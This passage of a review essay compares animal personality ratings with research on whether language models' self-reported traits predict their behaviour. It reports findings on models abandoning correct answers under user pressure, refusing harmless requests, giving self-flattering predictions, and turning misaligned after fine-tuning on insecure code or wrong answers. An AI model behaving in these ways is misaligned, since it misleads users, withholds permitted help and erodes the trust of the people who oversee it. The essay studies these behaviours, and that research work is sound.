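At Leipzig Zoo, keepers' ratings agreed best with behavior when the question described nearly the same act as the test. Most of Han and colleagues' questions and tasks are much less alike. They expected self-regulated models to be more sycophantic because flattering people well takes effort and self-control. Their predictions about sycophancy draw on studies of people, including research on how candidates present themselves in job interviews. Those candidates want the job, and presenting oneself well is a different kind of act from changing a yes to a no about a moral dilemma.

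Some of the tasks may also measure ability more than character. The card game's prompt states how many good and bad cards there are, what they are worth, and that the goal is to score as many points as possible. For any given mix of cards, choosing a certain number gives the best average score. A model that can work out that number should choose about that many cards each time, whatever its questionnaire score. Judging one's own confidence accurately is also largely a skill. Questionnaires and laboratory tasks agree poorly in people for similar reasons.

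Han and colleagues chose the tasks partly because they matter for how people use models, which is a good reason to study them. Their results indicate that the Big Five Inventory is a poor way to find out whether a model will agree with everything a user writes. Supporting the broader claim that a model's description of itself is unrelated to its behavior in general would require tasks that call for the traits more directly.

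### Persona prompts

Han and colleagues also deliberately changed the scores with persona prompts, which instruct a model to act as a character with given traits (for example, "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate"). They used three styles of persona prompt from earlier studies, each with three sets of adjectives, and compared the results with those from the general prompts. They expected an agreeable character to be more sycophantic and a self-regulated one to take fewer risks.

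| Persona prompt | What the researchers measured | Coefficients across the three styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeableness score | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-regulation score | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Conscientiousness score | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulated | Agreeableness score | −1.8 to −1.1 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

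The regressions use the model's scores to predict whether a run used the persona prompt, which reverses the usual order. For agreeableness, a typical coefficient of 3.95 means that each standard deviation of the score multiplies the odds that the run used the prompt by about 52. For sycophancy, the paper highlights a coefficient of 0.03, which raises the odds by 3 percent. The coefficients therefore measure how well a score predicts the prompt, not how many more answers the model changed. Sycophancy did predict the prompt in one of the three styles (*p* < .001), so the effect is better described as small and inconsistent than as absent.

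The large effect on the questionnaire is less informative than it looks because the prompts and the questionnaire share vocabulary. The agreeable prompts contain "cooperative", "supportive" and "compassionate", and the Big Five Inventory measures agreeableness with statements about cooperating and being kind and considerate. A model that only carried the prompt's adjectives over to the questionnaire would produce the whole effect. The self-regulation prompts contain "organized", "focused" and "persistent", which closely match the inventory's statements about being disorganized, easily distracted or persevering. This overlap may be why those prompts moved the conscientiousness score more than the self-regulation score they were meant to move.

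The sycophancy task, in which the model is instructed to choose the more ethical answer, shares almost no vocabulary with the agreeable prompts. A compassionate character has no obvious reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma because a user disagrees. A fairer comparison would measure behavior that matches the prompt as closely as the questionnaire does, such as how kindly a model replies to someone who is upset. Persona prompts reliably change the style of models' writing, according to Kocielnik and colleagues.

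Even so, this experiment is the most practically useful part of the paper. The researchers created the difference themselves instead of relying on accidental differences between runs. A developer who tells a model to be disciplined, and confirms with a questionnaire that it describes itself that way, should not assume that it will take fewer risks.

### Asking about the act itself

Kocielnik and colleagues examined whether the Big Five was the wrong questionnaire for predicting models' behavior. They tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, on the same four tasks, and compared the Big Five Inventory with a questionnaire based on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control lead to an intention to do something. One statement for the card game concerns the intention "to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions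 measured this way correlate about .47 with behavior. The contrast between the two questionnaires resembles the one in Leipzig between adjectives and descriptions of acts.

The specific questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite ways of behaving, such as playing cautiously and playing for gains. The two versions and 27 combinations of settings gave 54 observations per model and task. The researchers calculated the correlation within each model and then averaged over models. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in one arrangement and in separate conversations in the other.

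| Task | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific questionnaire, same conversation | Specific questionnaire, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .07 or less | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .07 or less | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .07 or less | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | .07 or less | −.59 | −.66 |

Across all four tasks, scores on the specific questionnaire correlated .25 with behavior in the same conversation, or .40 with the implicit bias task excluded. Three of the Big Five Inventory's 88 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and only one of those three was in the expected direction.

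The high figures for the same conversation need caution because the questionnaire and the model's answers remain in the text the model uses to produce its next answer, so the questionnaire can work like an instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues write that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tend to adopt it. The problem is similar to that of the keeper who rates her ferrets just after watching them, but more serious, because here the rating can change the behavior.

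The models' answers to the sycophancy questionnaire were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of .59), but their sycophantic behavior in one arrangement was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−.02). Whether a model gave in to the user apparently depended on what it had just read about giving in. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across tasks when the conversations were separate (.65 and .66).

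Honesty provides the best evidence that questionnaire scores and behavior are linked even when they are not measured in the same conversation. However, a few models account for most of that link, and the researchers call it provisional. The negative correlations for implicit bias are harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that models that express stronger intentions to avoid bias produce more of it, as sometimes happens in people who try to suppress a prejudice. But they describe reversing the sign of the behavior score to match each version of the questionnaire. If they did this, a model whose bias never changed could still produce a strong negative correlation because it endorsed the fair version more than the other one.

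Persona prompts did not restore the lost correlations. The prompts used 30 descriptions of varied characters instead of lists of trait words, which avoids some of the shared vocabulary in the earlier study. The descriptions made questionnaire answers more stable between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But they produced no new correlations with behavior in any model, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

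All of these correlations compare conditions within one model. Kocielnik and colleagues also report that differences between models in questionnaire scores are associated with differences in behavior, and consider questionnaires useful for choosing among models. This comparison between models is the closest to the animal studies, but 11 models are again too few to detect any but a very strong link.

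### Stated values and choices

Other researchers compare the values models state with the choices they make. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value they would put first in each of many pairs, and ranked the values from their answers. The models then chose between actions in risky scenarios, and the researchers ranked the same values by how often the models chose actions based on them. The two rankings correlated at −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the stated values and first in the choices.

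Each data point in these correlations is a value, so Claude's figure measures whether it acts on the values it states most strongly, not whether it cares more about privacy than GPT-4o does. If there were 20 values, a correlation would have to exceed about .45 in size to be significant, so Claude's −.318 may well be negative by chance. Unreliable measurement explains part of the gap between that figure and a perfect correlation. Claude's stated preferences agreed only moderately with each other when the researchers reworded the question (.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its choices were more consistent (.76). By the attenuation formula, this much unreliability would reduce even a perfect correlation to about .65, which is still far from −.318.

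The size of such gaps also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared forced choices with questions that allowed a neutral answer. Allowing neutral answers to questions about abstract values removed weak preferences and substantially raised the agreement between stated values and choices. Allowing them in the scenarios lowered the correlation to near zero or below, because many models then kept answering "it depends".

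In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 5.65 out of 7 on average, which the study converts to 77.5 percent, and chose the altruistic option in 65.6 percent of forced choices. The gap would suggest that models overrate themselves only if a percentage on the rating scale means the same as that percentage of choices. These averages also do not show whether the models with higher ratings chose altruistically more often.

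### Agents compared with each other

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison most like the animal studies. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web or editing files. The researchers analyzed 27,803 records of agents' work, which others had published, from 80 models. The tasks included programming, research and customer service, and nobody had designed them to reveal personality. The models were much newer than Han and colleagues' and included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

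Another language model labeled each step that an agent took, as planning, reasoning or executing, for example. A separate program counted kinds of words, such as pronouns and expressions of certainty. Together they produced 318 measures, which the researchers adjusted for the task and for the software around the model. They kept a measure only if it passed three tests:

- It had to be reliable within a task, with a correlation of at least .70 between two halves of a model's records (after the Spearman-Brown correction).
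- Differences between models had to carry over from one kind of task to another, with an average correlation of at least .30. The researchers took this threshold from Mischel's ceiling for people.
- At least 10 percent of the variation had to lie between models.

Seventy-nine measures passed, and they formed six components, four of which Zhao and colleagues matched to Big Five traits. This approach addresses several of the earlier problems with the behavioral data because the records are long, the behavior differs between models, and the questionnaire was not part of the conversation.

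| Component | High scorers | Closest Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | State what they will do next at almost every step | Conscientiousness |
| Deliberate | Analyze what they have just observed before acting | Conscientiousness |
| Responsible | Write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Agreeableness |
| Energetic | Describe their own checking, with words like "great" | Extraversion |

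The questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to the components. Planful correlated .12 with conscientiousness, and Energetic correlated .07 with extraversion. Responsible had the strongest correlation of the matched pairs, .20 in absolute value, but in the wrong direction. None of these correlations was significant. The average absolute correlation over all pairs, matched or not, was .11. The published *p*-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, and with that many models, the absolute correlations between unrelated measures would average about .10.

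This is the best evidence for a dissociation between models, but it doesn't rule out a correlation as strong as Mischel's .30. With 65 models, the 95 percent interval is about −.18 to .31 for the correlation of .07, and −.13 to .35 for the correlation of .12. The uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models are successive versions from the same developer and resemble each other. The result for Responsible is clearer, because its interval excludes a correlation of .30 in the expected direction.

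The matches are also loose, because Responsible and Energetic describe word choice. An agent that writes "please" while repairing a program is not necessarily more cooperative than one that doesn't. Newer models score much lower on Responsible (a correlation of −.68 with release date), and Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because training for agent work rewards brief writing. Models could become less polite in this way without treating people any differently.

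Planful and Deliberate come closer to behavior, but they depend on labels assigned by a model. When a person independently labeled 56 steps, agreement with the model was weak (.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, and the model labeled planning in twice as many steps as the person did. The averaged measures were very stable, with reliabilities of .85 or more for those based on actions. However, a model that makes the same labeling mistake thousands of times will also produce stable averages, so high reliability does not show that Planful measures planning as a person would recognize it.

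## Observer ratings of language models and accurate self-descriptions

Animal trait ratings come from people who have watched the animals, sometimes for years, while language models mostly rate themselves, often with no record of their past behavior. If a model's self-report score does not match its behavior, the model may have no lasting traits to rate, or it may have them and describe them inaccurately. Ratings by outsiders can help tell these possibilities apart, and some researchers have collected them from users and other models.

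### Chatbots rated by their users

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, had 500 people each use one chatbot. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their prompts. Each prompt assigned one of five tasks, such as interviewing a job applicant or planning a trip, and gave the chatbot five adjectives from the high or low end of one Big Five trait, each strengthened with "extremely". The user completed the task with the chatbot and then rated its personality on 15 statements, in a session designed to last 10 to 15 minutes. The chatbot answered three personality questionnaires about itself.

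The table shows how far the prompts moved each kind of score on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over the five tasks.

| Trait | Gap between high and low prompts, self-report | Gap between high and low prompts, users' ratings | Self-report with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.6 | 0.7 | .20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.4 | 2.4 | .58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 0.6 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | 3.8 | 1.0 | .33 |
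| Openness | 3.6 | 0.5 | .23 |

Changing the prompt moved the self-report scores across almost the full scale, but users saw a large difference only in agreeableness. In the emotional support task, users rated the chatbots with low-conscientiousness prompts as slightly more conscientious (3.97) than those with high-conscientiousness prompts (3.93).

Zou and colleagues conclude that self-report scores are a poor guide to how users perceive a chatbot. But the five correlations average .32, close to the .36 that a meta-analysis they cite found between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. The extreme prompts should have raised the correlations, while having only one user per chatbot must have lowered them. If a single user's rating has a reliability of .40, a true correlation of .50 would show up as .32. The .40 is a guess, because no two people rated the same chatbot. The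 correlations also appear to include all 500 chatbots, although only a fifth of them had instructions about any one trait.

The users also rated the quality of the interaction. Their personality ratings correlated with these quality ratings at up to .76, while the self-report scores correlated with them at .19 at most. This comparison unfairly favors the users' personality ratings, because the same person rated both personality and quality within minutes. Someone annoyed by a bad travel plan may rate the chatbot as both disorganized and unpleasant to use.

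Nobody coded the chatbots' behavior separately, so the users' ratings were the criterion. The study therefore compares two kinds of rating, like the studies that compare dog owners' judgments with strangers'. But Zou and colleagues kept the conversations, so another researcher could count, for example, how many questions each chatbot asked.

### Other models as observers

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, replaced the users with models. They created 100 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o with a persona prompt that set every Big Five trait at a level from 1 to 6. Fifteen observers, also played by GPT-4o, acted as friends, relatives and colleagues. Each observer talked with the simulated person in five everyday scenes, then rated that person on 50 statements with the conversations in its prompt. The simulated person rated itself on the same statements with its persona description,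 but not the conversations, in its prompt. Sixteen human raters also each read five conversations and filled in the questionnaire for one simulated person.

| Trait | Persona level with self-report | Persona level with observers | Human raters with self-report | Human raters with observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
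| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The self-report scores nearly reproduced the persona levels, as expected when the prompt contains the adjectives. The observers saw only the conversations. Their ratings agreed better with the human raters' (average correlation .59) than the self-reports did (.37), but with 16 raters a correlation must exceed about .50 to be significant, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be chance. The observers and human raters had also both read conversations, an advantage the trainer in Vienna also had from using the same video as the coders.

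The prompt for one simulated man, Ethan, set his agreeableness to the lowest possible level. He rated himself 1.7 out of 5, and the 15 observers gave him 3.0 on average. In the published conversation, he apologizes for not being much help and suggests distributing resources evenly, which is hardly disagreeable. The human raters' scores for agreeableness were also closer to the observers' (0.47 points apart on average) than to the self-reports (1.19 points). A persona prompt can apparently change a model's answers about itself more than its behavior.

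Huang and Hadfi also found that adding observers stopped helping after about five to seven, the number they recommend. Fifteen copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Using observers based on several different models would show how much of the leveling off is due to these shared mistakes.

### Two scores from one prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reported better agreement between questionnaires and behavior. They tested 18 models and concluded that questionnaire scores can be reliable and valid, especially in larger, instruction-tuned models. They based this partly on correlations with 11 other questionnaires, the kind of check Funder criticized in research on people. They also used adjectives in prompts to set a trait at one of nine levels, and collected both questionnaire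 answers and social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts. They compared the questionnaire scores with the personality inferred from the posts and concluded that the prompts had influenced both.

This shows that a persona prompt affects a model's writing, but it is a weaker test of the questionnaire, because the prompt alone could make the questionnaire answers and the writing agree. If a person is told to act shy, then ticks "shy" on a form and writes a shy letter, the form and the letter agree because the person followed the instruction both times.

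If two measures share only the prompt, their expected correlation is the product of each one's correlation with the prompt. In Huang and Hadfi's study, the extraversion level in the prompt correlated .95 with self-reports and .84 with observers' ratings, so the prompt alone would make the two sets of ratings correlate about .80. The published correlation is about .85. For conscientiousness, the prompt alone would produce .81, and the published correlation is .90. The small remainder may come from the adjectives, since two simulated people at the same level could have different ones.

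A task unrelated to the prompt is a stronger test because the prompt does not specify how to behave in it. A model told that it is talkative and energetic can write lively posts by following the description, but the description does not specify whether to ask more questions while repairing a program. Han and colleagues used tasks of this kind and found that persona prompts had little or inconsistent effect. The two results are compatible, because persona prompts may affect how a model writes much more than what it decides.

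### Planted differences

Researchers can also train a trait into a model instead of describing it in the prompt. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices. The examples did not describe the choices as risky, but when questioned, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure. The questions included no examples of the behavior, so the descriptions must have drawn on what the training had changed.

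This design resembles Steffen Hansen's breeding of fearful mink. The researchers know which models have the trait because they trained it into them, and they can compare these models with the original, which differs only in lacking the extra training. The training examples don't contain the adjectives used in the questions, so the models cannot simply repeat words from their training, as they can from a persona prompt.

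Planted differences are also large, which makes a link easier to detect. Suppose that self-descriptions correlate .80 with behavior among models with planted differences. If ordinary models differ only a quarter as much, and the scatter stays the same, the formula for restricted range gives a correlation of .32 among them. A clear result with planted differences and a weak one with ordinary models can therefore both be correct.

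*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar result for a trait that the training did not directly demonstrate. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions can start to produce toxic text in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to produce this effect, then reversed it with further fine-tuning. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves. The ratings rose and fell with the training, so a fixed style of answering cannot explain them.

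However, a model that has become generally hostile may also call itself harmful because that is a hostile thing to write. The rating would still be a useful warning, but it would be a symptom of the change, not an assessment of it. It might not reveal a narrower fault, such as a tendency to invent references. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) suggests such a limit, since a very small amount of fine-tuning produced accurate self-descriptions, but only in the domain of the training.

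### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

A model's self-description may be accurate without depending on anything particular to that model. A model that describes a typical chatbot will often be right about itself, just as a keeper who describes a typical rhinoceros will be right about most rhinoceroses.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behavior. Binder and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

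Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found little sign of such access when they asked about broader habits. They studied 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, in nine published tests of behavior. Each test covered many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was a school subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user objected. They then obtained predictions of these rates in several ways and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

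| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | .16 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | .28 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the exact test questions | .35 |
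| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | .53 |

Models' answers about AI agents in general predicted their behavior at least as well as their answers about themselves. A model's answers also fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own (.25 against .27). The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was more flattering answers. In tests where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than about AI agents in general.

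Most of the animal studies have no direct equivalent of the .04. It was calculated across conditions within each model, so it measures whether a model's self-report identifies the subjects on which it gives in more often. The same task for a keeper would be to say whether a ferret bites more over food or when a stranger picks it up. Mischel emphasized such situational patterns, which are less stable than averages even in people. A model's self-report could miss these patterns and still indicate correctly that it gives in more than other models do.

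Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to describe themselves by fine-tuning each on records of its own behavior. The training improved some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the models' behavior, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. In the risk-taking experiment, by contrast, the models were trained to behave differently, and their self-descriptions changed to match. Binder and colleagues' positive result concerned single answers, which a model might predict by producing the answer internally. A habit shows only across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single calculation inside the model represents it.

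### People's ratings of 25 different models

These studies compare prompts, fine-tuned versions or situations, whereas the animal studies compare individuals. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) treated each of 25 models from 17 developers as an individual. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviors that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, instead of using only a questionnaire written for people. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five components.

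Contreras then gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the resulting 2,500 answers online, so each model's score is based on about 37 ratings. Three other models each rated all the answers except those from their own developer's models. A program counted features of the text.

| Component | High scorers | Self-report with people's ratings | Self-report with judges' ratings | People's ratings with judges' ratings |
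|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stay within the request, withhold judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Add preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about the models, but self-report scores correlated only .09 on average with people's ratings (95 percent interval −.07 to .18). With 25 models, a single correlation must reach about .40 to be significant, so the results for individual components are much less certain. Guardedness is the most informative component, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable (.62) and still did not match the self-reports. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average,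 but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

The self-report scores correlated at least .965 from one set of runs to another. But when Contreras asked about the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the statements (−.07). Repeating a question 30 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, not whether it would report the same trait in another format.

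The Responsiveness result is a reason for caution about using models as raters. Self-reports agreed much more with the model judges than with human raters, although both groups rated the same kind of material. The difference is only just significant (*p* = .04, uncorrected for multiple tests), but it persisted after Contreras allowed for the length and formatting of the answers. Judges and self-raters may have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like, just as keepers can share assumptions about big males.

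Contreras also compares outsiders' ratings with counted behavior, as the animal studies do. People's ratings of Verbosity correlated .44 with the number of words per answer and .41 with the number of disclaimers. These correlations are close to the average of .42 for the dog trainer in Vienna, and they have the same weakness, because the ratings and the counts came from the same answers. Ratings of Responsiveness were hardly related to the amount of formatting (.11) or the number of exclamation marks (.06), neither of which is an obvious sign of it. Models that people rated as more guarded used fewer phrases typical of refusals (−.42). Contreras treats this as a fault in the list of phrases, so Guardedness has no usable behavior code.

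### A study of models built like the animal studies

No published study appears to combine outside raters who know the models from long use with separately coded behavior, though one could easily have escaped notice in such a fast-growing literature. Contreras comes closest, but his raters were strangers who read isolated answers. A matched study would start, as the Leipzig researchers did, with an adjective, a description of an act and a behavior code for each trait. These are possible examples:

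| Adjective | Description | Behavior code |
|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | Share of correct answers abandoned after an objection |
| Cautious | Refuses requests that are harmless | Share of a fixed set of harmless requests refused |
| Wordy | Adds explanations that nobody asked for | Words per answer to a fixed set of questions |
| Careful | Checks its work before reporting that it has finished | Share of programming tasks in which it runs a test first |

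Each individual would be one version of a model with fixed settings. Companies replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so an accurate rating of one model could seem wrong when compared with the behavior of its replacement.

As at Leipzig, each person should rate several individuals, in this case models they have used in their own work for some weeks. Keeping the raters blind to the behavior codes is easy, because a program can collect the codes in conversations that the raters never see. Keeping them blind to reputation is harder. Many people have read that one company's models are cautious or another's are blunt, and this could affect their ratings, as knowledge of rank may have affected the ratings of hyenas. The researchers could give the models neutral names, but experienced users may recognize a model by its style. Blandfort and Pawar cite work in which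 a program identified with high accuracy which model had written a text. It would help to ask the raters at the end which model they thought they had used, and to repeat the analysis without the ratings from those who guessed correctly.

Repeated observation is much easier with models than with animals. Models do not get sleepy, so most of the variation between occasions comes from the tasks and the wording, and a program can run hundreds of each over several weeks. The behavior records could therefore be very reliable, leaving the reliability of the raters as the main limit. In Contreras's study, agreement about single answers was between .18 and .43. If one user's rating has a reliability of .30, the average of four users' ratings has a reliability of .63 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A true correlation of .80 would then appear as about .64, even with a perfectly reliable behavior record.

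The number of models a study needs depends on the correlation the researchers expect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the .05 level. The calculations use Fisher's approximation, and the expected correlations come from the animal studies.

| Expected correlation | Where that size was found | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| .56 | Apes, keepers' ratings of described acts | 23 |
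| .42 | Border Collies, trainer's ratings | 43 |
| .35 | Apes, keepers' ratings of adjectives | 62 |
| .20 | Border Collies, owners' ratings | 194 |

Contreras similarly estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. All these numbers hold only if the models are independent, and models from one developer are more like littermates. If each developer contributes three models that correlate .50 with each other on both the ratings and the behavior, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × .50 × .50 = 1.5. The exact figure for a correlation of .40 then rises from 47 models to about 70. Adding developers would help more than adding models from the same ones.

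Each model should also answer the questionnaire about itself. With three methods, the researchers could see which one gives different results from the others, as the Leipzig study did for vigilance. If users' ratings matched the behavior and self-reports matched neither, models would have traits that people can recognize but the models describe badly. If users' ratings didn't match the behavior either, the problem might be the adjectives or the behavior codes.

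The agent records that Zhao and colleagues analyzed may already contain enough behavior data, but ratings by people who have used those models are missing. Programmers who have worked with several of the models could rate them, though they would know the brands, and some of the older models may no longer be available to try under a neutral name.
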